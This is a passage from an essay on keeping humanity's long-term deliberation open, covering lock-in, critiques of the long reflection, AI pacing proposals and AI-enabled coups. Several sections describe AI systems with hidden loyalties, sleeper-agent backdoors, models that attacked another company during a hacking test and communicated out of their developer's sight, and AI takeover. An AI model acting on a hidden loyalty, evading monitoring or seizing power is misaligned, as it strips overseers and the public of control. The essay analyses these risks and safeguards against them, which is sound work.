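Much longer lives could have a similar effect. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind or train a close imitation of it, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

People could also design their successors. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator could design citizens to approve of him, and would then not need to spy on them. MacAskill worries about designed preferences even in free societies. If moral progress depends partly on new generations that do not inherit their elders' views, a society that designed its young to agree with it might stop making progress. People might also alter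 their own minds. For example, a religious zealot might choose to become incapable of doubt.

Settling space could permanently determine who owns nearly everything. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever gets them first can keep them. MacAskill thinks small spacecraft could reach every star system in the Milky Way, and other galaxies too, using the energy the Sun gives out in minutes or hours. Star systems might therefore first be allocated soon after superintelligence. He notes that permanent ownership would not in itself amount to lock-in, since ideas can spread even where borders never move.

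A government could keep power indefinitely without having permanent control from the start. It might secure its power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, then forty, and so on. MacAskill calls this lock-in escape velocity. Whether this works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. If the government has a 10% chance of falling in every term, however long the term is, it will eventually fall, but it has a 35% chance of surviving ten terms, or more than 10,000 years. If the risk halves with each term, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the government has about an 81% chance of never falling. For a government to have any chance of lasting forever, its yearly risk of falling must decline faster than in inverse proportion to its age. A government could therefore reach escape velocity before the technology for permanent control exists, by holding power until that technology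 arrives.

One can accept all of this and still doubt the third part of MacAskill's standard, that the effects on value are predictable. An end to ageing would surely change the long-term future, but it is hard to say whether for better or worse. He makes a stronger case about particular outcomes. For example, he thinks people likely to become global dictators are unusually likely to be sadistic or psychopathic.

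He also points out that people who try to prevent AI takeover for the sake of the long-term future already judge that a civilisation run by humans would be better than one run by misaligned AI. They therefore can't easily dismiss comparisons between human futures as hopeless. The case for enabling conditions depends only on the modest judgement that the future will probably go better if people can still discover and correct their mistakes.

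### Deliberation that protects itself

Good outcomes could persist too. Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that a great future takes far too many correct decisions to reach by luck, so it would almost certainly need a process that reliably makes good ones. He calls a state "good reflective governance" if its process and starting point are good enough to reach something great eventually. People in that state would understand how much depends on the process, and would take care to pass it on in at least as good a condition. He therefore expects good reflective governance to preserve itself, and compares it to a basin that a ball is unlikely to roll out of.

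A bad process could preserve itself just as well. A dictator might reflect carefully, miss what is valuable and still make sure that his successors reasoned as he did. Nobody yet knows exactly what a good process requires, so Cotton-Barratt advises against committing to any particular version. He worries more about leaving something out than about including too much, because people who reason well can discard what they don't need. He accepts, though, that some ingredients could corrupt the process. For now he would encourage truth-seeking, cooperation, sincerity and tools that support them. He admits that he has only an intuition that the basin is wide enough for us to land in.

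This advice is hard to follow if some agreements are possible only in the next few years, because people will then have to choose parts of the process before they understand it. The most cautious approach is to secure what almost any good process would need and leave the rest of the design open.

### What the lists have in common

The lists of what to secure overlap a good deal, though they mix conditions with ways of bringing them about. MacAskill and Moorhouse want to prevent extreme concentrations of power, partly by spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties. They also want to help responsible people into positions of influence, build AI tools for collective decisions, and make it easier for governments to use AI. They propose starting to design institutions for digital beings and for resources in space, spreading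 understanding of what may be coming, slowing the intelligence explosion, and working out in advance which values AI should have.

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill lists many of the same ideas and adds preventing catastrophes short of extinction, because such catastrophes could destroy democracies and leave people less trusting. He warns that he has not vetted these ideas deeply and expects many to turn out misguided or even harmful. His description of viatopia in the same series also allows for many moral views.

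One can sort the lists by asking what deliberation would lack without each item. If someone seizes power, everyone else's deliberation, however good, will not affect what happens. The test for deferral is also clearest in this case, because whoever seizes power controls the help that later people would need to undo the seizure.

Advocates of deferral expect much of the improvement in judgement to come from AI, so the people who deliberate later also need AI advisers they can trust and access. MacAskill guesses that society is more likely to rely on such advice too little than too much.

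Dissent appears on the lists mostly as part of describing a good society, but MacAskill gives a reason for it when he discusses dictators. Moral progress often depends on open debate, in which people feel pressure to justify their views to opponents. A dictator need never face that pressure, and a population designed to agree would not feel it because it would contain no opponents.

Even after deliberating well, people need working institutions to turn their many views into one decision. MacAskill has a low opinion of the present ones. Under plurality voting, each voter names a single candidate and so gives almost no information about what they want. Researchers have known of better methods for decades, yet he knows of no major institution that has adopted them to a significant degree. Superintelligent advice might not help much, because a new method changes who has power, and those who do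 well under the old one resist it.

The other items on the lists are less fundamental. Slower AI development would give people more time to secure the four conditions. People may want to defer questions such as the rights of digital beings and the division of space, so the aim for now is to keep early rules from settling them permanently. MacAskill suggests that new laws and institutions should lapse unless people renew them, and cites Thomas Jefferson's view that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years.

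The need for responsible leaders is harder to dismiss, since they would improve nearly everything else. But someone has to judge who is responsible. MacAskill thinks people should distrust their own judgement about this, especially if they conclude that they themselves should hold power, because power can change the person who gains it.

### Survival or the conditions

Work on the four conditions competes with work on survival for people and money. An invented example shows how the two compare. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century. If each of the four conditions also has an 80% chance of holding, and they are independent of each other, all four will hold about 41% of the time, or roughly 40%. Let the future be worth 1 if humanity survives and the conditions hold, 0.1 if it survives and they don't, and 0 if it does not survive. The expected value is:

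0.8 × (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.8 × 0.46 = 0.368

Raising the chance of survival by five points, to 85%, gives 0.85 × 0.46 = 0.391. Raising the chance that the conditions hold by five points, to 45%, gives 0.8 × (0.45 + 0.055) = 0.404. The second increase adds more than one and a half times as much value as the first.

MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell use a similar model in *Better Futures*, multiplying the probability of survival by the expected value of the future if humanity survives. With their illustrative figures of 80% and 10%, a one-point rise in the value of the future does eight times as much good as a one-point rise in the chance of survival. Their ratio is larger than in the example above because they assume a surviving humanity can expect only 10% of the best outcome, rather than 46%.

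The result changes with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Gain from five more points of survival | Gain from five more points on the conditions |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.023 | 0.036 |
| A future without the conditions is worth 0.5 | 0.035 | 0.020 |
| The conditions already have an 80% chance | 0.041 | 0.036 |
| Survival has only a 50% chance | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| Worlds saved by work on survival have a 20% chance of meeting the conditions | 0.014 | 0.036 |

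The result depends most on the value assigned to a future without the conditions. Work on the conditions does more good than work on survival if that value is below about 0.29, and less if it is above. Someone who expects people to get by under bad institutions will choose a high value, while someone who expects a lasting dictatorship will choose a low one, perhaps even a negative one.

The last row reflects the point in MacAskill's series that a world that needs saving is more likely to be badly coordinated, so the future that survival work saves may be worse than average. Giving extinction a value of zero is also debatable. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals survived. If that civilisation were worth 0.1, raising the chance of survival by five percentage points would add only 0.018.

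The result also depends on whether the four conditions are independent. If they always held or failed together, all four would hold 80% of the time, as in the third row, and survival would come out slightly ahead. MacAskill notes that a related argument seems to favour putting one person in charge of every major decision, since a single good decision-maker might get everything right at once. He is suspicious of this argument because centralised power has a terrible record.

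The example also assumes that adding five points to the conditions takes the same effort as adding five to survival. If that effort could add eight points to survival instead, working on survival would be better. The strongest argument against his own view, according to MacAskill, is that efforts to improve the conditions might not work. For this reason, he claims only that improving the future is of roughly similar priority to making sure there is one.

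## The view that holding the future open would do more harm than good

MacAskill's main worry about his proposals was that they might not work. Some critics fear that attempts to hold the future open would succeed but leave humanity worse off. To keep a large decision open, someone has to stop people from making it, perhaps for a very long time. The critics doubt that anyone could do this without building an oppressive authority or spoiling the deliberation the delay was meant to allow. Most of them had the long reflection in mind, so only some of their points apply to more modest plans.

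### Small changes that nobody can undo

The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, starts from the observation that most irreversible change has no single moment of decision. People's choices are correlated, partly because they want and expect similar things. Within a few decades, these choices can add up to a change so deep that undoing it would cost an enormous amount, even if it is possible in principle. As cars spread, for example, one family buys a car, a shop moves to the edge of town, and the council closes a tram line. Each step is easy to reverse, but after fifty years a whole country has homes and jobs in places that make sense only for drivers.

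If societies change like this, watching a few dangerous projects would not be enough to prevent irreversible change. Preventing nuclear war or pandemics takes coordination on a few exceptional events, but preventing slow, cumulative change for centuries would mean supervising ordinary life everywhere. Hanson thinks such supervision would amount to a world government.

He also doubts that the period would ever end. People who grew up in a static world devoted to discussing values would come to see it as normal, and many would see it as ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could block every attempt. Suppose that after a century 75% of people want to end the reflection, but the rules demand 80%. If each new generation is a little fonder of the static world than the last, the vote will never pass. Ord's suggestion of a large supermajority for irreversible steps would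 guard against haste, but it could also keep the reflection going forever.

Some of Hanson's readers attribute the disagreement to differing values. His book *The Age of Em* describes an economy of copied human minds that many people would find bleak, but he sees much of value in it. Others reply that most societies in history changed very slowly, so people may be better suited to a static world than he thinks. Neither reply addresses his claim about enforcement.

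Ord answers this objection in comments on Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026). He says that neither he nor MacAskill ever proposed banning all new technology until the reflection is over, and he calls that idea a straw man. Under his proposal, people would delay only radical technologies and choices, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy. They would wait until they were sure the risk was low, had found a safer version, or had learned that they could not avoid the risk. Ord would not set up a formal structure, because humanity has made moral progress for three thousand years without one. *For A Deep Reflection* also clarifies that Ord never meant the long reflection as an exact blueprint.

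Hanson's broader reading of the proposal was somewhat understandable, because Ord's rule was to minimise lock-in, which can happen gradually. Ord's clarification makes the objection much weaker against delaying space settlement, because somebody would have to take the radical step of launching a probe. The objection remains stronger against delaying superintelligence, because companies improve AI in small steps and people adapt to each one. A society could come to rely on machines for most of its decisions without anyone taking a step that looked radical.

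Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few limited areas, for a limited time, to think about especially important actions. He and Ord therefore disagree mainly about how many areas to include and how long to wait.

### Whether safety can come before the large decisions

Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020), objects to Ord's proposal that humanity make itself safe first and reflect afterwards. He argues that making humanity safe would require making some of the decisions that the reflection was meant to settle.

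Nuclear war is his clearest case. Scientists understand the technology fairly well, and the danger comes from politics. Removing that danger might take a world government, or one dominant power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and people would want to reflect before deciding whether to create either. The same problem affects MacAskill's 2018 hope that some of the people reflecting might have enhanced their intelligence, because whether humans should redesign themselves is one of the largest questions they would face.

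The target is also very demanding. If humanity hopes to last until the final stars burn out, in roughly 100 trillion years, with a total extinction risk of no more than 0.1%, the yearly risk must average about one in 10¹⁷. A more realistic aim is a yearly risk that keeps falling fast enough for the total to stay low, which is the same condition that would let a government last forever. Either way, people would need institutions that could hold risk down indefinitely, and designing them would itself be a momentous choice.

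Stocker doubts that a reflection would last even if humanity managed to begin one. Ten thousand years is about 500 generations, and most of them would have to give up gains for the sake of very distant descendants. Anyone who thinks the first group to explore the galaxy will get a huge reward has a reason to break the agreement to wait. People who expect someone else to break it have less reason to wait, so the expectation alone could end the reflection. Stocker thinks only authoritarian institutions could prevent this, and creating them would be another large decision made too early.

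Whether the reflection lasts depends heavily on how long it needs to be. If, for example, there were a one in a thousand chance each year that somebody breaks out, the reflection would have a 95% chance of lasting 50 years, a 90% chance of lasting a century, a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and about a one in 22,000 chance of lasting ten thousand.

Stocker thinks the best reply to his argument is that the reflection could be very short. By one estimate, all the humans who have ever lived performed about 10³⁶ mental operations, and a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² every second. If computation can settle moral questions, such a machine might do so within days. But people would first have to build it, and they could make a disastrous choice before it is finished.

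Ord concedes that removing every trap and only then reflecting is a simplification. He still wants to "put out the current fires and develop good fire defenses" before settling down to think, and he expects later traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice them. Dai is less hopeful because he thinks humans are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, easy to manipulate, and unaware of how incompetent they are. Even people safe from every outside danger could talk themselves into a lasting error, or stop deliberating too early because they were overconfident. Dai thinks humanity will be secure only once it has largely corrected these flaws.

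*Long reflection*, an EA Forum wiki entry, concludes more mildly that reducing risk and keeping options open conflict so often that it may make no sense to treat them as separate stages. This seems right. People who set up institutions now will inevitably choose some that last, but they can prefer ones their successors could change.

### Closing some options to keep others

Because of the same difficulty, measures that keep some options open can permanently close off others. Suppose a treaty banned settlement probes until humanity had agreed on rules for space. Its inspectors would need access to every launch site and every factory that could build a probe, and its fleet would have to be able to shoot down any probe that escaped. After a century, the treaty organisation might be so powerful that nobody could abolish it. Humanity could still choose how to settle space, but it could no longer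 choose to live without such an organisation.

Research makes the problem worse. People can't plan for the distant future without knowing which technologies are possible, but some of what they discover could be dangerous in the wrong hands. The organisation would then have a reason to control research, and perhaps discussion of it. Some people might break away because they feared too much control, and others might try to disarm their rivals first because they thought the controls would be too weak.

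One way to limit the damage is to agree in advance on how the period will end. A fixed date is simple, but nobody knows how long people will need. Participants could instead continue for as long as new arguments are still changing people's minds, but under that test, people who are too frightened to change their minds look the same as people who have finished thinking. Participants could also agree on a fallback in case they never reach consensus, such as dividing resources among the remaining camps or holding a vote under rules fixed at the start. The fallback would also be a form of lock-in, though a much smaller one than a permanent authority.

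MacAskill's suggestion that laws should lapse unless people renew them bears on Hanson's worry, because if renewing a ban requires a supermajority, a minority can end the ban but cannot prolong it. However, one impatient bloc could then let the ban expire before anyone is ready. Whether it is worse to end a ban too early or too late depends on what it covers. Ending a ban too early might do limited harm if it covers a medical treatment, but might lead to human extinction if it covers a weapon that could kill everyone.

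### Thinking in a society that stands still

Other critics worry more about the quality of the thinking. Beliefs stay accurate in large part because being wrong has consequences. Hunters who misunderstand animals go hungry, and firms that misjudge their customers go bankrupt. Engineering also trains people to follow a chain of logic and admit mistakes, which are useful habits in moral philosophy.

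If a society halted growth and competition, ideas would still spread, but more of them would spread because they were fun to believe or because believers punished doubters. Growth also lets most people become better off at once. Without it, one person's gain is usually another's loss, so people would have more reason to use moral arguments to claim a larger share.

Migration could supply some of the missing feedback. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill treats people's decisions to move as some evidence that the society they join is better for them. But he also considers international rules to keep any country from becoming so populous that its culture could conquer the others. Such a limit would close the countries that people most wanted to join, so migration would no longer show what people prefer.

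Most of this objection applies to a halt in growth, which Ord did not propose. His model was the Renaissance. Stocker makes a related point that is harder to answer. A philosopher's circumstances can produce the strengths of the work as well as its faults, so we can't assume that Aristotle, who defended slavery, would have written better philosophy if he had not lived in a slave society. Thucydides wanted his history of the Peloponnesian War to last for all time, but he could not have written it without living through that war. Circumstances would also shape the work of philosophers during the reflection. If their society had created and destroyed trillions of conscious AI systems to reach that stage, they might defend the practice much as Aristotle defended slavery.

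A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* raised a similar worry about long chains of reasoning. Any step may be wrong, so the more steps people take before checking their conclusions against the world, the more likely they are to have made a serious mistake. If each step is 99% reliable and the errors are independent, an argument of 100 steps has a 37% chance of being free of errors. Better advisers could make each step more reliable, but they would still have to guess how people would experience a way of life that nobody had tried.

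The reader concluded that moral reflection should continue during expansion and should not delay it much. Another response is to try changes on a small scale, where people can undo them. A town could test a new way of sharing wealth and abandon it after ten years. Ord's version of the reflection allows such trials because it delays only radical steps. People would learn much less from small trials about choices that exist only on a vast scale, such as how to divide a galaxy.

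### How much calendar time deliberation needs

If MacAskill is right that AI could make the period of reflection short, many of these objections are weaker. With the invented figures above, a five-year period would have a 99.5% chance of surviving, and few people would grow up knowing nothing else.

Ord can't use this reply as easily. He says he pictured the reflection happening before superintelligence, and he thinks MacAskill did too. In the meantime, people would rely on narrower, safer tools, like Wikipedia and theorem-proving software. Ideally, he would give the process thousands of years. MacAskill, by contrast, designed viatopia for a world that already has superintelligence. His reply therefore shortens the reflection only for people who have already decided to build superintelligence, which is one of the decisions Ord would postpone.

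In *How long is the long reflection?* (Forethought's *ForeWord*, 2026), Stefan Torges doubts that superintelligence would shorten the long reflection so much. He distinguishes learning, which means coming to more accurate beliefs, from "becoming", which means changing what one values and how one decides. AI could speed up learning enormously by producing evidence and arguments in parallel. People could then accept its conclusions at once or take longer to understand them. Torges expects that most people will soon defer to AI on factual questions, because it will keep turning out to be right and those who defer will do better.

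Reflection that changes what a person wants is different, because predicting the change does not bring it about. Suppose an adviser simulates a man's future and reports that, after years of reflection, he would give up his desire for revenge. He still wants revenge after hearing this, and to lose the desire he has to go through something like those years himself. He also has to choose which process of reflection the adviser should simulate, and different processes may give different answers.

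Predicting his choice doesn't help him either. If the adviser says that he will forgive his enemy, and he does, then either he would have done so anyway or the prediction pushed him into it. He can't escape the problem by leaving the decision to an AI, because he must still choose whether the AI serves his present values or the values he would come to hold. Torges thinks most of this problem would remain even if there were a moral truth, since people would still have to become the kind of people who act on it.

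On this view, people change through experience and practice, at the pace of a human life or perhaps over generations, and an AI can at best act as a mentor or a friend. Torges concludes that humanity can choose how long to reflect. It could finish reflecting within months only by handing almost all of the work to AI, and people alive now might then have to live in a world built for values they don't share.

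Torges makes a good case that information alone does not determine what someone values. He gives less support for his claim about pace. People sometimes change their values within weeks, after a bereavement or a friendship with someone they had despised, and a patient adviser who knew them well might bring about such changes more often. But sudden changes made under the influence of a brilliant persuader also deserve the most suspicion.

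The time people need also depends on the decision. Someone can support a temporary ban on settling other galaxies without changing much as a person, but may have to change a great deal to choose what to fill them with. If the hardest decisions take a few decades of ordinary life, the period of deliberation would be short enough to have a reasonable chance of lasting, though far longer than the months some people now expect.

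### Buying time

If people need decades to deliberate and AI may transform the world within a few years, one condition for deliberating wisely is having enough time. That requires someone to slow AI down, or at least be able to.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Fortune (2026), they included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces the text. The signatories wrote that companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with the risks, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international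 effort to develop the technical and governance tools that would make a slowdown possible, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing more exactly, as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. It also tentatively proposes American regulation to complement an earlier, more ambitious plan for international action.

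The distinction between slowing AI and being able to slow it predates the statement. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes an "Off Switch", the legal, technical and institutional infrastructure that would let humanity halt AI development whenever it chose. People who disagree about whether to halt might still agree to build the switch. A halt could be long, since learning to proceed safely might take decades of research.

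Others want to go straight to a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would stop dangerous advances while leaving people free to use today's safe applications. The Future of Life Institute's earlier open letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence had over 50,000 signatories when the Center for AI Safety covered it.

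Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes how alarm grew during the summer, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. People discovered only afterwards that OpenAI had spent months training models that shared what amounted to a message board. This is bad news for any plan to pace AI, because outsiders can hardly enforce a limit on systems that the developer itself fails to monitor.

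In September, Amodei made his own proposal in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which, according to the news agency ANI, called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Evaluators can tell outsiders how fast a company is moving, but they do not slow it down.

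A letter that month on the New York State Assembly website (2026) went further and called on all frontier companies to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", which they would negotiate together and third parties could verify. The signatories did not see this as a substitute for government action, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond.

These appeals have brought endorsements, promises about evaluators and more detailed plans, but none of these would yet let anyone slow development across the industry.

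One objection to slowing down is that China would catch up with the United States. Avi Parrack disputes this in an October 2026 article for Forethought, arguing that America's real advantage is its computing power for AI, about nine times China's, rather than a lead of a few months. If the United States used only a third of that computing power, it would still have three times as much as China. The argument is weaker if Chinese developers can easily copy American advances, or if China builds data centres quickly during the slowdown. An agreement between the two countries would be safer for both, but only if each could check that the other was keeping to it.

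Pacing AI fits the exception that Hanson allowed, because it slows one area of technology for a limited time. It fits less well if the delay lasts for decades and governments have to track every large collection of computer chips. The paradox of preserving options also applies, because whoever can decide which developers may build the most capable AI has an enormous advantage over everyone else, and could stop rivals while continuing in secret. Who holds that power therefore matters as much as whether the pacing works.

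## Whether deliberation would survive a seizure of power

Whoever controlled the pace of AI might use that advantage to take over a country. In the past, seizing power also required many willing helpers. Several researchers fear that AI will make those helpers unnecessary before anyone finds another way to restrain the people at the top.

### Why rulers have needed other people

Dean Ball argues in *These Parchment Barriers* that political power has always rested on labour. Ball heads an OpenAI team that studies how free societies should adapt to AI, though he writes that the views are his own. Rulers need soldiers and police to use force, officials to run the state, and workers whose taxes pay for it all. They need some cooperation from each group, and the modern state grew out of long bargaining between rulers, the owners of capital and the people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point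 out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even dictators depend on others in this way.

Coups have failed because of this dependence. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government sent tanks into Moscow and confined President Gorbachev to his holiday home. Some units refused to storm the Russian parliament, others changed sides, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Ball thinks AI could end the dependence. Autonomous weapons could do the work of soldiers and police, data centres could replace the revenue from people's work, and software could run most of the bureaucracy. The state would then no longer need most people's consent and would have less reason to look after them. Governments now benefit from having healthy, contented citizens, who produce more, pay more tax and rarely rebel. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025) makes this point about democracies in particular.

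### How AI could replace accomplices

Davidson and colleagues consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields useful for seizing power, such as strategy, weapons development and hacking. They identify three risk factors: AI systems openly loyal to the head of an institution, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to strong capabilities.

They worry most about open loyalty in the armed forces. A head of state could press for military AI systems that put his orders above the law. Generals will be cautious about adopting such systems, but competition with a rival country could hurry them.

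*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) describes a safeguard that an army would lose under AI command. Orders become more detailed as they travel down the chain of command, until an instruction to take an island has become a course for one ship. The officers and soldiers along the way nearly always obey, but occasionally they question an order that makes no sense on the ground, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse one that is plainly illegal. A corrupt order from the top therefore does not automatically move the whole force.

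Automation is removing these people from the bottom up. The US Air Force is developing drones that fly under the direction of a single crewed aircraft, in place of human wingmen. Torges expects other drones to take a general objective, break it into tasks and assign those tasks to a swarm. In principle, this process could continue until only the person at the top is left. The danger rises well before then, because it depends on how few people control enough of the force to win.

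Suppose a coup needs the obedience of 100 unit commanders, each with an independent 5% chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If three people control the same force, the chance is about 86%. Real officers watch each other and try to guess who will win, so their decisions are not independent. Davidson and colleagues note that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, because they kept other forces from intervening. Human armies are therefore a weaker check than they would be if officers decided independently, but automation would weaken that check further.

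Loyal AI could also help an elected leader seize power without soldiers in the streets. Systems in government offices could watch opponents, censor them and spread propaganda until elections no longer threatened him. Strikes would do little if machines could take over the strikers' jobs. Once in control, he could replace the people who had helped him, including his closest allies.

An AI system has a hidden loyalty if it is disposed to serve someone's interests without its users knowing. Davidson and colleagues think the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to create one, especially if AI systems have replaced most of their staff. A chief executive could then tell these systems to build successors that were secretly loyal to him, and those successors would make the next generation loyal to him too. Eventually a government might buy such systems for its army, believing that they would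 obey the law.

There is only partial evidence that AI models could carry a hidden loyalty to one person. Researchers have planted simple hidden behaviours in models called "sleeper agents", which behave normally until a cue triggers them. Nobody has shown that a broad loyalty to one person could pass intact through several generations of models. However, fewer employees would be able to notice an attempt than at any company today.

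Exclusive access to advanced AI could give a small group an enormous staff. Davidson and colleagues use an estimate from the research group Epoch that the largest AI company will have computing power of about 10²³ operations per second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as the brain does, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies of a human-level worker. Davidson and colleagues consider the upper end more plausible. Even a million is many more than the 130,000 people the Manhattan Project employed at its peak, and that project depended on its workers' continued cooperation.

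Company leaders or officials could keep these systems to themselves, citing security. They could then use them to persuade people, find loopholes in a constitution, or develop weapons without human staff who might expose the project. Exclusive access also makes the other two risk factors worse. A president could ask for advice on which military systems would stay loyal to him, and a chief executive could hide a system's loyalty to him better than outsiders could look for it.

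In these accounts, the person who seizes power need not have set out to become a dictator. Davidson and colleagues think the most plausible culprit wants much more modest power at first. He might also believe that unless he acts, a catastrophe will follow or someone worse will take over.

There are reasons to doubt that a seizure of power will happen. Hadshar observes that mature democracies almost never have coups, and that AI progress may not accelerate enough to put one developer far ahead. Strong competition would also put capable models in many hands. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, describes a hopeful scenario in which citizens use AI to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their own past statements. Competition between companies helps against a chief executive who wants exclusive access, but much less against a head of state, who may command the army's machines whichever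 company built them.

### Who is likely to do it

In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (November 2026), Torges put the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that people solve alignment. The figure combines his gut feeling with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut feelings, and he gives wide ranges.

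His breakdown of who would seize power is more useful than the total. Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes through a company leader alone come to about 8%, mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

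If Torges is right, giving a president more control over AI companies would reduce the 8% but might increase the rest. Davidson and colleagues recommend that both the executive and the legislature acquire the expertise to oversee AI projects, and Torges's estimate makes the legislature's role look more important. His estimate also limits the chance of meeting the first enabling condition. On his assumptions, the chance of avoiding extreme concentration is at most 77%, and that figure counts a world in which 200 people decide everything as a success.

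If people do not solve alignment, AI systems might take power for themselves. In lectures published in November 2026, Christiano said that there is a high risk of such a takeover within three years. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can, but hoped the actual chance would be much lower because they will not do so. He added that no model can determine the number and that someone else might reasonably say 10% or 90%. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls misalignment a real risk but rejects the argument from first principles that it is inevitable or even probable. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* goes further and finds little evidence that AI agents act of their own volition, although it accepts that non-autonomous software can do terrible damage. An AI takeover would end the influence of human deliberation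 on the world more completely than any coup, because no person's change of mind would matter. Davidson and colleagues warn that someone might seize power with AI systems that only appear loyal, and then lose it to them.

### What one ruler would do to deliberation

After a seizure of power, only the ruler's conclusions would count, so the quality of his thinking would matter a great deal. The way he gained power would make his thinking worse.

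Anyone who plans a coup with the help of AI has to avoid or retrain any system that would object, so a ruler who seized power this way would begin with AI advisers selected not to question whether he should rule. He could order a more candid adviser later, but he would set its instructions, and nobody could make him keep it if he disliked its advice.

A usurper would lose human critics too. Someone who criticises him may also be organising against him, and he would find it hard to tell. Cheap AI surveillance would let him treat every critic as a possible rival. People might stop voicing disagreement even if he never banned it, and years later he could take their silence as evidence that his views were correct.

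A gradual seizure might do this to a whole society without anyone noticing. Hadshar illustrates it with an invented company, Apex, which supplies the AI systems used by a powerful government council. The systems subtly favour Apex. When the president proposes blocking a merger that would give the company control of most of the country's computing power for AI, the council's economic models predict collapse, and the proposal fails. Citizens ask their own AI advisers about the merger and get a persuasive case for it, because the advisers are weaker versions of the same companies' models. Parliament, the press and elections still exist in this story. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a similar outcome in which voters go along with a handful of oligarchs because they are getting rich.

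Such a story is hard to test, because a lack of visible trouble is not evidence for or against it. But it shows why the first condition must rule out more than a military takeover. People who still vote but get all their information from systems that one group controls are in much the same position as the subjects of a dictator.

How long a ruler can hold seized power depends on how much of the world he controls. If he controls one country, foreign governments may be able to prevent him from making his control permanent, although they might also sign treaties that forbid them to interfere. The prospects are worse if the country leads the world in AI. Davidson and colleagues think that a coup there could eventually give the coup's leaders control of everyone else, and that AI systems could then pursue those leaders' goals indefinitely.

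However, some readers of MacAskill and Moorhouse hoped that a ruler would reflect and come to do what is right. That is possible, and a ruling group of 25 people could even hold a real debate.

A ruler who seized power and sincerely wanted to deliberate would have to be open to learning that he should give it up. He would then have good reason to restore free elections and an independent press early on, because he would learn more from people who could safely contradict him. If he waited until he had finished reflecting, he would be exempting his own position from that reflection. He might answer that someone worse would take over if he stepped down. But the same belief can lead people to seize power, and it could always be used to justify keeping it, since there is always someone who might be worse.

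A reflective dictator could still be better than extinction or a cruel dictator, which is a reason to want any future ruler to have honest advisers. But it doesn't justify worrying less about seizures of power, because nobody can check a usurper's sincerity beforehand or replace him afterwards.

### Safeguards and who would have to adopt them

Davidson and colleagues divide the work of prevention between AI developers and governments. In most cases, the people who could undo a safeguard include the people it restrains:

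| Safeguard | Who has to adopt it | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that forbid AI systems to help with a coup or to insert hidden loyalties | Developers | The developer, by retraining the model |
| Independent tests of whether models follow the rules, and audits for hidden loyalties | Developers, with outside testers | The developer, unless a law or contract requires them |
| Security that stops even senior executives from using an unrestricted model | Developers | Senior executives, if they control the security staff |
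| Sharing information and capabilities with several independent bodies | Developers | The developer, though the other bodies would notice |
| Skilled oversight by both the executive and the legislature | Governments | Both branches together, or a dominant executive |
| Several suppliers of military AI, and no one person in command of enough of it for a coup | Governments and armed forces | The executive, unless the rule is a law that courts enforce |

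Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader might remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. But they argue that no one person can cancel government oversight or software-enforced contract terms. They also think some leaders will consider a coup only if an easy opportunity comes up. Removing a safeguard also takes time and can warn everyone else.

The safeguards have to be working by the time AI can substantially help with a coup. The veil of ignorance applies here too, since most powerful people could still lose out to a rival and so have a reason to agree to safeguards now.

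Torges takes nuclear weapons as a model because a handful of people have long controlled their overwhelming force. Nuclear states protect the integrity of command by ensuring that weapons respond only to genuine orders. They practise containment by limiting how much of the force any one compromised person or system can reach. They also check the soundness of command, for example by requiring more than one person to commit the force or by allowing subordinates to refuse an illegal order.

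Commanders welcome safeguards for integrity and containment, which protect their control against hackers and misaligned systems. They often resist checks on soundness because these constrain the commander, who typically has to agree to them. So an army that automates under ordinary incentives will probably be secure against outsiders and obedient to whoever is in charge. Checks on soundness matter most for preventing a coup, and people who care about later deliberation would have to push for them.

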